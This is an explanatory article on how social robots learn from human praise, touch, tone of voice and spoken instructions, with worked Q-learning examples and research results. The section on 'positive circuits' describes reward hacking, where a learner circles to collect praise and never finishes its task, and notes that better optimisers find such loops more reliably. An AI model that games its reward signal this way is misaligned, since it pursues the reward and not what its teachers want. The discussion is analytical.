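| Average per training session | Ordinary Q-learning | With undo |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.4 | 3.87 |
| Actions before the first success | 208.9 | 164.9 |
| Total actions | 255.7 | 224.2 |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 |

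The difference in total actions could easily have been due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. The drop in early failures matters most for a robot in a home, where failures can cause damage and the owner will not wait long for a first success. For social behaviour, the idea works only where the robot can reverse its action. A robot that has come too close can back away when its owner disapproves, but it cannot take back a tactless remark.

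Leonardo, a physical robot in the same laboratory, responded to criticism in almost the opposite way. It learned tasks from spoken instructions and then demonstrated them. If the teacher said "not quite", Leonardo stayed where it was and waited for her to lead it through the missing steps, which it added to its record of the task. A robot that hears only "no" has to work out whether to wait for more steps because its demonstration is incomplete, or to undo what it did because the demonstration has gone wrong.

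### When praise makes going in circles pay

A bias towards praise can stop a robot from finishing its task. Suppose an owner is teaching a robot to bring her a cup. Handing it over earns 1 and ends the task. The robot could instead take a turn round the table, which brings it back to the same place, and she encourages it with 0.2 each time. If we count each turn as one step, the value of circling forever is

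0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + … = 0.2 / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.5, circling is worth 0.4 and handing over the cup is worth 1, so the robot hands it over. At 0.8 the two are worth the same, and at 0.9 circling is worth 2. The robot faces the same choice whenever it returns, so with any discount factor above 0.8 it will never hand over the cup.

Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They studied it more fully in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), where people used two keys, worth 1 and −1, to train a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route to the goal took 19 moves.

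The robot used TAMER's reward model to predict its trainer's feedback, but it did not simply choose the action with the best prediction. A second program, called value iteration, calculated the long-term value V of each square s by combining the predicted reward R_H for a move a with the value of the square s′ it led to:

V(s) = max over a of [R_H(s, a) + γV(s′)]

It recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, so the robot soon behaved almost perfectly according to its current reward model. If the robot still failed to reach the goal, the cause was how it valued future praise, not slow learning.

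Most trainers (86.6%) created positive circuits. The robots did best with low discount factors, and their performance collapsed as the factor approached 1. Among the robots with high discount factors, those that performed well had received the most negative reward. Knox and Stone found a similar decline when they tested different discount factors on reward models from 19 people who had trained a simulated car in an earlier experiment. That test is weaker, because those people had watched a car that acted only on immediate reward, and they might have taught differently if they had seen it going in circles.

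One remedy is to discount future rewards heavily. TAMER sets the discount factor, γ, to 0. Most earlier projects with human trainers also used values below the 0.9 or more that is usual with programmed rewards. These values are comparable only if the time steps are equally long. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only about 13% of its full value.

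As with TAMER, the trainer has to teach every turn and cannot just reward the robot for reaching its owner. If somebody leaves a chair in the robot's usual path, its training gives it no incentive to find another way there.

Knox and Stone also tried making the task continuous. When the robot reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, and the program counted the praise it earned there as a consequence of reaching the goal. Robots then performed well at all discount factors below 1. One was the first known to succeed with a discount factor as high as 0.99 and fairly long steps, and there was evidence that it had learned where the goal was instead of only a sequence of moves.

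Making the task continuous removes the penalty for finishing, but the task still has to earn more reward over time than the detour. In the cup example, circling is worth 20 when γ is 0.99. If the robot is ready to hand over another cup four steps after each delivery, and earns nothing in between, repeated deliveries are worth 1 / (1 − 0.99⁴), or about 25, so it will deliver. If the trip takes ten steps, deliveries are worth only about 10.5, and the robot will go back to circling.

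The remedy also relied on a world small enough for the program to keep recalculating every square. Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with programs that mostly updated the squares near the robot, as Q-learning and many other methods do. Performance fell even in the continuous task, apparently because the trainers' rewards were generally positive. A robot in a home has far too many states to recalculate, so it is more likely to work like these programs.

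### Praise as a message

Positive circuits look like a mistake by the trainer only if she expects the robot to add up its rewards. Psychologists distinguish two accounts of how people teach with rewards and punishments. In one, teachers *reinforce* the behaviour they want by making sure it earns the most reward. In the other, they *communicate* by using rewards and punishments to show which behaviour they want, and they expect the learner to work out what they mean.

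A dog owner wants her dog to walk around a flower bed to the door. She gives 1 for each step in the right direction and −0.5 for each step back. A learner that adds up its rewards can step forward and back indefinitely, gaining 0.5 each time. If she is using the rewards as reinforcement, she should punish a step back at least as heavily as she rewards a step forward. This is unnecessary if she is only communicating which way to go, since both signals already point to the door.

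Psychologists tested the two accounts by asking people to train virtual animals. In one experiment, people gave feedback on isolated actions, and in another they taught a learner whose behaviour changed during training. In both, the feedback fitted the communicative account better. That account also fits what happened in Sophie's Kitchen, where players praised a bowl that the robot had not touched, which makes sense as a message but not as a reward for past behaviour.

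Loops of actions that keep earning reward are a serious problem for algorithms that maximise it. A better optimiser finds these loops more reliably, so improving the algorithm can make the robot's behaviour worse. This reward hacking can occur even when the teacher's feedback is clear and the program works as designed. A safer approach is to treat feedback as evidence about what the teacher wants, as policy shaping does.

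Designers who treat feedback as communication still have to work out what it means, because people use the same "good" to approve of an action, suggest the next one and encourage the robot. Separate channels for these messages, such as Thomaz's right mouse button, remove some of the guesswork.

### When feedback dries up

People often comment less as training goes on, which Akalin and Loutfi attribute to boredom or fatigue. This can undo earlier teaching if the program counts silence as a reward of zero. Suppose nodding has a value of 0.8 and waving has a value of 0.3, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0. After two nods without comment, the value of nodding falls to 0.2, so the robot will start waving even though its owner never disapproved of nodding.

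Feedback does not always decline. It rose in Sophie's Kitchen, where players could see the robot improving, took part in only one session and earned more money if it did well. An owner who lives with a robot for months has less reason to keep commenting on its greetings.

People also fall silent for reasons other than boredom or approval. Sophie's players stopped sending messages about objects because they thought the robot was ignoring them. People who taught Leonardo sometimes paused until the robot made eye contact, which they took to mean it was ready for the next step. Teaching would stall if a robot waited for instruction without looking up. A program would be wrong to treat either silence as a judgement of the last action.

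### Novices and children as teachers

A trainer's experience can make a large difference. Akalin and Loutfi describe an experiment by Suay and colleagues in which experts taught a robot a task within a set time, but inexperienced people could not. One suggested solution was to show trainers the robot's current policy, though Akalin and Loutfi warn that such a display may confuse novices unless it is very simple.

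Thomaz's online players were not experts either, and the changes to Sophie helped them without requiring them to understand Q-learning. This approach seems more promising for household robots, because owners already know how to point at an object such as a bowl and will not study the details of the learning algorithm.

Children have also taught robots by reward. In one game, 30 children aged seven and eight taught Kaspar, a child-sized humanoid robot, which of six toy animals stood at each of three places. Kaspar pointed to a toy and guessed its name, and a child pressed a green button for a right guess or a red one for a wrong guess. Before each guess, Kaspar said how sure it was. The program measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is highest when all options are equally likely. With six equally likely names, the entropy was about 2.6, and Kaspar said it had no idea. When the entropy was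 below 0.5, Kaspar said it was sure.

Kaspar needed about 4.2 trials to learn each name, including one in which it repeated the correct answer. Crossing off each wrong name and trying another would have taken 4.5 trials on average. The children's feedback must therefore have been fairly accurate, though the task was easy because each guess was plainly right or wrong. Nine children with autism got similar results in a pilot version of the game. The small remote control caused the most difficulty, because children pressed it by accident or hit the wrong button. The researchers replaced it with two large buttons on a box and added a beep to confirm each press. Without the beep, a child who thought a press hadn't worked could have pressed again and given the robot the same reward twice.

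A child would find it harder to teach a robot good manners than the names of toys. A toy elephant has a correct name, but a child might sincerely approve of a robot that interrupts adults or follows visitors around.

### What the robot shows its teacher

Kaspar's remarks about its own uncertainty were meant to help the children understand its mistakes, but the children's success does not show whether the remarks helped. Thomaz had compared players who could see a learner's uncertainty with players who could not. In one version of Sophie's Kitchen, the robot looked for one second at each object it was considering before it acted. If several actions had similar values, it looked around for longer.

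Players who saw Sophie's gaze gave more of their guidance when the robot needed it. They gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had at least three equally good options, compared with 36% among players who did not see the gaze. They gave 79% when Sophie had three options or fewer, compared with 85% among the other players. (Situations with exactly three options count in both categories.) However, the gaze also made Sophie wait longer when it was uncertain, which gave players more time to help, so some of the effect may have come from the pause.

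Leonardo had a much more expressive body, with over 20 moving parts in its face alone. It pricked up its ears when someone spoke, looked where people pointed, and leaned forward with a hand to its ear when it had not understood. Thomaz had 21 people teach Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons and then tell it to switch them all on. In half the sessions it used these cues, and in the other half it looked straight ahead and showed its confusion only when asked. The analysis covers 18 of the 21 people, nine in each group.

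People took 105 seconds on average with the cues and 176 seconds without them, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Almost all the benefit came from sessions with mistakes. When there were at least two errors, people took 112 seconds with the cues and 293 without. When there was at most one error, they were slightly faster without the cues, at 82 seconds compared with 90. Each of these subgroups had only a few people, but the videos suggest a plausible reason. If someone pointed to the blue button and Leonardo kept looking at the red one, the person could see the misunderstanding immediately and correct it. Without the cues, people found out only when the robot pressed the wrong button, and then had to work out where the misunderstanding had started.

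These people taught with words and gestures instead of rewards, but gaze should help with rewards for the same reason. An owner who can see that the robot is attending to the cup will know that it may credit her "good" to something it did with the cup. In another version of the system, Leonardo looked happy after praise and sad after criticism, to show that it had registered the feedback. But a sad face might make people reluctant to criticise the robot, and they already tend to praise too much.

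de Greeff and Belpaeme (2015), in *Why Robots Should Be Social*, tested whether a physical robot could get better lessons by showing what it wanted to learn. Their robot, LightHead, had an animated face projected onto a mask and a robot arm for a neck. In each of 50 rounds, a person silently chose one of three animals on a touchscreen and gave its category, such as "reptile" or "insect". The robot guessed which animal the person meant and learned from the answer. For half of the 38 people in the analysis, the robot first looked at the animal it most needed to learn about and expressed interest in it.

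That robot learned faster and better. People still chose the animals, so the improvement came from their willingness to follow the robot's interests. Women responded to the robot's requests more than men did, although only nine women and ten men saw those requests. LightHead appeared to study the pictures, but its program received a list of each animal's features directly. A household robot would have to recognise for itself what it did not understand before it could ask its owner for the right lesson.

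## Learning from touch

Touch is harder for a learning program to interpret than a button press, which it receives as a value of 1 or −1. The program receives a touch as a stream of sensor readings and must first work out whether the person meant it as feedback. Someone who puts a hand on a robot dog's back may be caressing it, pushing it aside or leaning on it to get up from the sofa.

People who can talk to a robot use touch less than speech. In one user study with Sony's AIBO, participants gave 78% of their feedback by speech, 21% by touch and less than 1% by gesture. Touch is still worth sensing because a push can show a robot arm which way to go better than words can, and a handshake is part of the social behaviour that the robot is supposed to learn.

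### From contact to a message

The simplest touch sensors register only whether there is contact. *A survey of Tactile Human–Robot Interactions* (Argall and Billard, 2010) lists what more elaborate sensors can measure: the location, area and duration of the contact, the strength and direction of the force, vibration, and temperature.

A robot's sense of touch also depends on what covers its sensors. Hard shells survive knocks, but they spread the force over a whole panel, so the robot can locate a touch only roughly. Engineers had mostly used them to detect collisions. By 2010, soft skins with sensors embedded in silicone or foam could locate a touch to within millimetres, and they are more pleasant to touch. But a robot covered in soft skin touches itself whenever it bends a joint, a problem Argall and Billard describe in CB2, a child-sized android. If a learning program mistook this contact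 for a pat, it would reward the robot for bending its elbow. CB2's designers planned to filter out these touches using timing and information about the robot's own movements.

A program needs to track how the sensor readings change over time to tell a stroke from a tap. A stroke is typically a light pressure that moves across neighbouring sensors for a second or two, while a tap is a brief peak in one place. Someone leaning on the robot produces a long, steady force. A designer can write these differences as rules or train a classifier on labelled examples, but some touches will not fit the rules or resemble the examples. A hearty pat on the back is as brief and forceful as a slap, and a small child's caress can be rough.

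The seal robot PARO has sensors under its fur that measure the strength and location of a force. These measurements can distinguish a light touch from a heavy one, but a heavy touch might be a blow or a tight hug. The Huggable, a robot that looks like a stuffed animal, has a skin with more kinds of sensor. It detects very soft touches through changes in an electric field, and it uses the electric field and temperature to distinguish a person from an object. It can therefore ignore a cushion that falls on it, but not a person who bumps into it by accident. The skin also registers "pain", defined as a sharp reading in any sensor. Because this definition doesn't take intention into account, a clumsy friend could cause pain too.

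Sony avoided most of this interpretation by giving AIBO's owners a code. According to *Using the head sensor of AIBO*, a page from the robot's manual, an owner praises the dog by gently pressing its head sensor backwards and scolds it by gently pressing the sensor forwards. Because both presses are gentle, the robot only has to detect their direction. But people have to know the code, and a visitor who affectionately strokes the dog's head from back to front may be scolding it. The manual also describes a simple solution to the problem of credit assignment. The press makes AIBO do more or less of its *current* behaviour, so an owner who wants to reward a trick has to press before the dog moves on.

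A robot can also learn how a particular owner expresses approval. In another project, people played games with an AIBO robot dog on a computer-generated playfield. The program classed each move as good or bad, used this to predict whether the player was about to praise or criticise the dog, and recorded the touches and words that followed. This reverses the usual process, in which the meaning of the feedback is known and the robot learns which behaviour is good. The method depends on people reacting as predicted. If a player pats the dog to console it after a bad move, it learns that a pat means disapproval.

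Argall and Billard warn that as a robot's skin becomes more sensitive, people may find it harder to know exactly what the robot detects, which could make their feedback worse. An owner can easily understand a single switch on the head, but she is less likely to realise that a robot with hundreds of sensors has registered her sleeve brushing against its arm.

Some robots treat touch as information about the situation rather than as a score for an action. Francois, Polani and Dautenhahn programmed an AIBO to classify children's styles of play while they were playing and adapt its behaviour to them. They aimed to keep the interaction neither too strong nor too weak, and to encourage kinds of touch that might be useful in therapy. In reinforcement learning, a rough grab can be part of the state, as a sign that a child is overexcited. If the program recorded the same grab as a reward of −1, the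 robot would instead become less likely to repeat whatever it had just done.

### Strokes and taps as reward

Akalin and Loutfi describe only two projects in which people used the robot's own touch sensors to give reward. One is Barraquand and Crowley's work with AIBO, the robot dog that learned from caresses and taps whether to bark or play. They ran five experiments with different versions of Q-learning, starting with the standard one.

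In the standard version, behaviour that the teacher had approved of lost value when the teacher gradually stopped responding, because Q-learning counts silence as a reward of zero. For instance, if playing has a value of 0.8 and barking 0.3, and only immediate reward counts, two silences at a learning rate of 0.5 reduce the value of playing to 0.2, and the dog barks again.

Barraquand and Crowley concluded that the learning rate should change as the dog learned. In the second experiment, they used asynchronous Q-learning, which can have a different learning rate for each pair of state and action. The program lowered the rate for a pair as that pair came up again. The dog learned faster than with standard Q-learning. It also forgot more slowly, because the learning rate was much smaller by the time the feedback stopped.

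In the example, if the learning rate for playing has fallen to 0.05, it takes 20 silences instead of two for the value of playing to drop below that of barking. The dog still forgets, but the owner has much more time to caress it again.

A low learning rate also makes it harder for the owner to change what she has taught the dog. If she has a baby and wants the dog to stop playing at the door, she has to tap it seven times before the value of playing falls below 0.3. At the original rate of 0.5, one tap would have been enough. A designer could avoid this trade-off by using a low rate for silence and a higher one for touches, so that the dog keeps its habits when ignored but can still learn from a tap.

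Another modification dealt with the delay between an action and the teacher's touch. Barraquand and Crowley used an eligibility trace, the fading record of recent actions that COACH also uses, and made a caress affect actions further back in time than a tap did. For example, if the dog played and then barked before the teacher touched it, a caress might give barking full credit and playing half, while a tap might give barking full blame and playing only a tenth. This would make sense if people caress a dog for a whole episode of good behaviour but tap it for what it is doing at that moment. The trace made learning more efficient than in classical Q-learning, but it still gives the most credit to the latest action, so the teacher may unintentionally reward some barking.

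Barraquand and Crowley also found that it helped to apply what the dog had learned to similar situations, which they called analogy. If a caress has taught the dog to play when one person comes to the door, the dog can also try playing when two people arrive. This saves the owner from teaching every case separately, but the program needs a way to identify similar situations. This can be difficult because the dog's sensors may barely distinguish a guest carrying a tray of glasses from one with empty hands.

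Akalin and Loutfi report the direction of these improvements but not their size, and the robot dog's task is easy because it only has to choose between barking and playing. The experiments are more useful as evidence about the learning rule. The same caresses and taps can have lasting or short-lived effects, depending on how the program handles the time between touches.

The other project, by Yang and colleagues, used Pepper, a humanoid robot. They combined human reward with *homeostasis*, in which the robot acts to keep internal quantities, called drives, within a desired range. The drives triggered the robot's services, which people then evaluated by touch. Touching Pepper's head was positive feedback, touching its left hand was negative, and touching its right hand meant the service was "dispensable".

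The third signal is useful if people use it to mean that they did not need the service. With only two signals, someone who receives a well-performed but unnecessary reminder has to choose between praising the reminder and punishing it. However, touching a robot's left hand is not a natural way to criticise it. A person who holds that hand affectionately would be telling Pepper that it had done something wrong. Yang and colleagues trained the robot in simulation before using it with people, so it did not have to learn everything from touch.

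### A handshake as the goal

In these projects, people touched the robot to evaluate something else it had done. *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017) made the touch itself the robot's goal. A Pepper robot in a cafeteria, a department reception and several common rooms learned to greet people by trying to get them to shake its hand.

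Pepper could wait while moving its head at random, look towards a person, wave and say hello, or offer its right hand. When it offered its hand, it held it out for a few seconds, and a touch sensor under a soft woollen glove detected whether anyone had taken it. If so, the robot grasped the person's hand, said "Nice to meet you" and received a reward of 1. If not, it lowered its hand and received −0.1. The reward for the other three actions was always 0.

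The robot chose its actions using a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the Q-values of actions directly from images. A table like the one for the imaginary robot dog would not work, because almost every camera image is different and would need its own row. One part of the network processed greyscale images and another processed depth images, which show how far away things are. Each part received its eight most recent images and estimated a value for each of the four actions. The program put the two sets of values on a common scale, averaged them and picked the action with the highest result, except when it was exploring.

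Pepper interacted with people for about four hours a day over 14 days and took 13,938 steps. The program stored each experience and trained the network while the robot was resting, because pausing to calculate in the middle of a greeting would have been rude. The chance of a random, exploratory action was meant to fall from 100% to 10% over 28,000 steps, but the experiment ended about halfway through. Pepper was therefore still choosing at random about 55% of the time on the last day, so most people who met it saw very little of the policy it was learning.

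Qureshi and colleagues tested the final network on new recordings. They showed three volunteers each scene with the network's chosen action and asked whether the choice was right. If the majority said no, the volunteers agreed on a better action. The network appears to have chosen the right action in 90.7% of scenes, the figure listed as the true positive rate. This rate was 71.8% with greyscale images alone and 66.2% with depth images alone. The reported accuracy was 95.3%, but the published figures are consistent only if each scene counts as four yes-or-no decisions, one for each action. A wrong choice then counts as two errors out of four, because the network picked an action it should have rejected and rejected one it should have picked.

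The individual choices were often sensible. The network chose to wait when someone was working on a laptop, had their hands full or was walking away. It chose to wave at a person coming down the stairs, and to look at someone who was taking its picture instead of offering a hand. In one sequence, two people appeared, and the robot looked at them, waved and then got a handshake.

Looking and waving earned no reward themselves. The robot could still learn to value them because its discount factor of 0.99 made a handshake a few steps later worth almost as much as an immediate one. It could therefore learn a whole sequence of greeting behaviour from a single touch sensor.

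The test has some weaknesses. The volunteers saw the robot's decision before they judged it, which may have made them more willing to accept it. They also judged whether a greeting looked appropriate in a recording, which doesn't show whether the people in the cafeteria had wanted one. The touch sensor couldn't show this either, because it registered the same success whether a person was delighted to meet the robot or took its hand out of politeness.

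### When it pays to offer a hand

The rewards determine how confident the robot has to be before it offers its hand. Let p be the chance that a person accepts. An offer then earns 1 with probability p and −0.1 with probability 1 − p, so its average immediate reward is

p − 0.1 × (1 − p) = 1.1p − 0.1

The other actions earn nothing, so offering a hand is the better choice whenever this number is above 0, which happens when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. If the robot meets 100 people and only ten want to shake hands, offering to everyone earns 10 points for the handshakes and loses 9 for the refusals. The robot gains one point overall but makes 90 unwanted offers.

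More generally, if the penalty for a refusal is c, offering is worthwhile when p is greater than c / (1 + c). Qureshi and colleagues trained networks with five different penalties, which give the following thresholds.

| Penalty for a refusal | Chance of acceptance above which an offer pays | Refusals that cancel out one handshake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 9% | 10 |
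| 0.2 | 17% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |

The robot's behaviour changed as expected from the calculation. With no penalty, it always tried to shake hands, and with a penalty of 1 it was reluctant to. Qureshi and colleagues described this as a change from amiable to rude, although someone who had repeatedly declined a handshake might find the persistent robot ruder. A penalty of 0.1 gave the best results with the volunteers.

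This threshold applies only to immediate reward. Pepper also counted future handshakes, so it could do better by waiting for the right moment. For example, a person might have a 30% chance of accepting now and an 80% chance after a wave, but leave after the first offer. Offering immediately has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.07 = 0.23. Waving first has an expected reward of 0.99 × (0.8 − 0.02), or about 0.77, so the robot should wave even though 30% is well above the threshold. This may be one reason the network with the 0.1 penalty was fairly discreet in the test scenes.

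The prospect of future rewards can also make the robot more persistent. If someone stays nearby and has a 10% chance of accepting each new handshake, every offer has a small positive value, and a refusal gives the robot no reason to stop. The reward is also the same for a first handshake and a second one with the same person. The network received only the last eight images, so it had no record of whom the robot had already greeted.

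A higher penalty would make the robot more careful, but the right penalty depends on how much an unwanted offer bothers people, which the robot did not measure. The program gave the same −0.1 whether a person failed to notice the hand or stepped back in alarm. If an unwanted offer is half as bad as a handshake is good, the robot should offer its hand only when the chance of acceptance is at least 33%. A penalty of 0.1 would then make it offer too often, and more training would only make it better at finding people with a 10% chance of accepting.

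### Pushing the robot into a better movement

A physical correction shows the robot what to do instead, which a caress or a refused hand does not. For example, if a robot is about to pass a cup too close to its owner's face, she can push its arm away.

To use such a correction, the robot has to sense the direction and strength of the push, or at least how far the push moved its arm. It then has to decide what the push was for. Argall and Billard distinguish contact that interferes with a robot's behaviour, such as a collision, from contact that contributes to the behaviour and contact that helps to develop it. Up to 2010, most research had not dealt with contact that helps to develop behaviour. The same force on an arm could be any of the three kinds. A robot that treats a push only as interference will move its arm back to the planned path as soon as the owner lets go, and she will have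 to push it again the next time.

To learn from the push, the robot needs some description of what people might care about. Suppose it scores each path by adding up *features*, each multiplied by a weight that represents how much the owner likes that feature. Here the features are the cup's distance from her face and its height above the table. The robot plans to pass the cup 0.3 metres from her face and 0.6 metres above the table. She pushes the arm outwards and down, so the cup passes 0.5 metres from her face and 0.3 metres above the table.

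If the program assumes that she prefers the new path, it should change the weights so that this path scores higher compared with the old one. A simple rule is

new weight = old weight + α × (feature after the push − feature before the push)

With a step size α of 1, the weight for distance rises by 0.2 and the weight for height falls by 0.3. When the robot next plans a movement, it will tend to keep the cup further away and lower down. It will do this on other paths too, because the program has changed its estimate of what she wants, not just the path she corrected.

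The estimate may be wrong, though. She may have only wanted the cup away from her face, and pushed down because that was the easiest way to move the arm. In that case, the robot has also wrongly learned that she likes cups to be low, and it may start dragging them across the table. This is another form of credit assignment, in which the robot has to decide which feature a push was about, just as it has to decide which action a button press was about.

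The program could change only one weight after each push. That would prevent some unintended learning, but it would still have to pick the right weight. If it picked the weight for the feature that changed most, it would adjust the weight for height in this example and miss what the owner wanted.

More corrections can help if they differ. Suppose the robot later moves a cup near the table and the owner pushes the arm outwards and up, which adds 0.2 metres to the distance and 0.3 metres to the height. The changes to the height weight from the two corrections cancel out, while the distance weight has risen by 0.4 in total. If she always pushes outwards and down, the robot cannot separate the two preferences. It also cannot learn about anything missing from its list of features. If she pushed the arm because the cup was dripping on her book, the robot will still attribute the push to distance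 and height.

Accidental contact is a greater problem with a moving arm than with a head sensor, because people regularly bump into the arm. For safety, the robot should give way to any unexpected force, but it does not have to learn from every one. When learning, it could ignore very brief contact, for instance, or wait for a second similar push before making a large change. Either precaution would make it slower to respond to an owner's deliberate corrections.

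Pushing works only for behaviour that a hand can change. An owner can lower the robot's arm or hold it back from a doorway, but she can't correct a badly timed joke by pushing.

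## Learning from speech

An owner can use speech to correct the timing of a robot's joke, which she cannot do by physically moving the robot. Suppose the robot interrupts her phone call with a joke, and she answers in an irritated voice, "Funny, but wait until I've hung up." She expresses disapproval with her tone and approval with the word "funny", then tells the robot what to do instead.

A program can detect the tone from the sound itself by measuring pitch and loudness over time. To detect approval in the words, it first has to turn the sound into text. It can convert either kind of approval into a number that changes its estimate of how good the joke was, just as a button press would. But a single number can't represent the instruction "wait until I've hung up". The program has to use that part of the remark to change something else, such as the robot's next action or its record of what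 the owner prefers.

### Approval in the tone of voice

Parents praise and scold babies who do not yet understand words, and studies have found that mothers do this with similar pitch patterns in several languages. Praise has an exaggerated rise and fall in pitch, while a prohibition is low, loud and abrupt. Breazeal and Aryananda (2002), in *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, used these patterns to let people praise and scold Kismet, an expressive robot with a childlike face. Its appearance helped because people who treat a robot as a baby exaggerate their tone, which makes the tone easier to classify.

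Kismet's program measured the pitch and energy of each remark, not its words. It removed pitch values that were probably noise and calculated a set of features from the rest. It then compared these features with 726 recorded examples of praise, prohibition, comfort, calls for attention and neutral speech. The speakers were two women who often interacted with Kismet. A program trained on a few familiar voices usually recognises them better than a general one would, so this training suits a household robot but not one in a shop.

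At the time, state-of-the-art programs sorted voices into five emotions with about 80% accuracy. Some mistakes matter more than others, because a robot that mistakes a prohibition for neutral speech misses a lesson, while one that mistakes it for praise learns the opposite of what the speaker meant. Breazeal and Aryananda therefore preferred the first kind of error. Kismet also showed through its face and posture how it had classified a remark, so people could repeat themselves if it was wrong.

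In Breazeal and Aryananda's system, a person's tone changed Kismet's simulated emotional state. They planned to use tone later to reinforce behaviour. Kim and colleagues did use tone as a reward, according to *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024). Their robot used Q-learning and three measures of the energy in its tutor's voice to learn to wave in the way that best satisfied the tutor. Tenorio and colleagues instead used particular words as rewards, regardless of tone. In their vocabulary of 250 words, "excellent" gave a reward of 50 and "terrible" gave −50.

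Knierim and colleagues tested what *prosody* (tone, rhythm and stress) adds to the words "yes" and "no". In each of 14 pairs of people, one person, the teacher, watched a character that had to carry a nut to a squirrel without hitting a bomb. The teacher could say only "yes" or "no", and believed that a program was controlling the character. The other person was actually steering it by listening to the teacher, and could see only an empty grid.

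Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" significantly more loudly and with more energy than "yes", so tone could help a robot that had not heard the word clearly. Tone was less useful for judging *how* good a move was. Knierim and colleagues compared the teachers' loudness with the advantage of each move, measured against the best available play, and found a significant correlation for only three teachers. If a designer made a loud "yes" worth more than a quiet one, the reward would often reflect how the teacher spoke instead of how good the move was. The teachers had also been told to speak as if to a two-year-old, so tone might carry even less information in ordinary conversation.

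### Learning what an instruction means

Words like "yes" have an obvious value, but a household may have its own words for what it wants. Suppose an owner says "budge" when the robot is in her way. The programmer did not include this word, and the robot does not know which action it refers to.

*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) presents a method for learning the meaning of such signals during the task. The robot keeps one table of how strongly it prefers each action in each situation, and another of how strongly it prefers each action after each signal. When feedback changes a preference in the first table, the program makes the same change in the second.

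For example, the owner says "budge" in the hallway, and the robot tries moving aside. She praises it, so the program raises the value of moving aside in two tables, once as an action for the hallway and once as a meaning of "budge". Later she says "budge" at the kitchen door, where the robot has not yet learned what to do. The program follows the table with the larger gap between the values of its best and second-best actions. Here that is the table for signals, so the robot moves aside at its first attempt. The program also stores which signal she gave in which place, so she does not have to keep repeating it.

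When many situations call for the same few actions, a robot has much less to learn if it learns action preferences for each signal instead of each situation. With 100 situations and nine actions, it would normally have to learn 900 preferences. With nine signals, it needs to learn only 81, plus which signal belongs to each situation.

In simulation, 99% of sessions on an object-sorting task finished learning within 103 steps when the teacher gave instructions as well as feedback, compared with 503 steps with feedback alone. When the robot received the wrong signal 30% of the time, instructions still made learning faster in 97% of sessions. When the signal was wrong 50% of the time, 99% of sessions finished within 1,011 steps, about twice as many as with feedback alone. This is a concern for speech because background noise can easily cause errors.

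Najar and colleagues also tested the method on Baxter, a two-armed robot. In the harder of two versions of the task, average training time fell from 67 minutes to 31. The first author was the teacher and used hand gestures for instructions and head movements for feedback. The method could work the same way with spoken words, but the robot would first have to recognise that two slightly different sounds were the same word.

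A robot can also learn the wrong meaning for an instruction when several actions are acceptable. In a simulated maze with more than one good route, a robot that learned from a computed reward sometimes found a good move other than the one the teacher intended, and learned that move as the instruction's meaning. When the teacher gave instructions in only half of the positions, learning took longer than with no instructions at all. Adding the teacher's feedback solved the problem, because the simulated teacher rejected every move except the one it meant. A real owner may be less strict. If she uses "budge" to mean "step back" but praises the robot for stepping sideways, it will learn the wrong meaning.

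### From a sentence to a lesson

Newer systems use language models to interpret what people say, because these models have already learned the usual meanings of words such as "budge" from text. Speech recognition software turns the owner's remark into text. The program then sends it to a language model, along with a description of the robot's recent behaviour and a list of its possible actions, and asks for an answer in a fixed format that ordinary code can read.

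If the owner says "Funny, but wait until I've hung up", the model might produce a reward of 1 for the joke, a new plan to stay quiet until the call ends, and the note "no jokes during phone calls". The reward changes the robot's policy, while the plan changes only its current behaviour. The program stores the note and adds it to the language model's instructions the next time the owner is on the phone, so the robot can behave differently without further training. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) surveys research on storing and retrieving feedback in this way. An owner can read and delete a written note, but not a change inside a neural network. However, the note helps only if the program retrieves it at the right time, and a program that searches for "phone" might miss a video call.

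Designers also have to decide how much of the original language to pass on to the learning program. *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (2025) proposes translating people's reports into numbers first, so that the decision-making program does not need to process language. This makes the translation easier to inspect but loses anything the numbers cannot express. Other systems give the learning program the text itself.

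Rewording an instruction can change a robot's behaviour without changing its policy. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The researchers leave this model unchanged and search for sentences that work better than the original instruction. They then train a second model to produce such sentences, with a safeguard against unnecessary steering in unfamiliar situations. Although a machine rather than the robot's owner writes these sentences, the approach assumes that rephrasing a request can improve the result. A robot that fails to follow a clear instruction may therefore have understood the task but responded poorly to the wording.

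### Praise, correction and guidance with ECLAIR

People who teach by talking rarely limit themselves to one kind of feedback. *Teachable Robots for Education*, a doctoral thesis (Tarakli, 2025), presents ECLAIR, a system that accepts evaluations of the robot's last action, corrections of it, and guidance about the next one. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the speech, and GPT-3.5 separates each remark into these three kinds of feedback. The model should return "None" for any kind the remark does not contain.

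In Tarakli's example, the robot has just moved left, and the teacher tells it that this was wrong, that it should have gone right, and that it should now try going up. The language model returns an evaluation of −1, the correction "right" and the guidance "up". The program then makes these changes:

- Evaluation h: new Q(left) = old Q(left) + α × (h − old Q(left))
- Correction: new Q(right) = old Q(right) + α × (1 − old Q(right))
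- Guidance: the next action is "up"

If both values start at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.5, the value of moving left falls to −0.5 and the value of moving right rises to 0.5. The correction works like praise for an action that the robot has not taken. The guidance makes the robot move up this time but changes no values, so the robot will not learn to do so again unless the teacher then praises the move.

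Sophie's teachers praised a bowl to get the robot to pick it up, but with ECLAIR they could have told the robot to do so.

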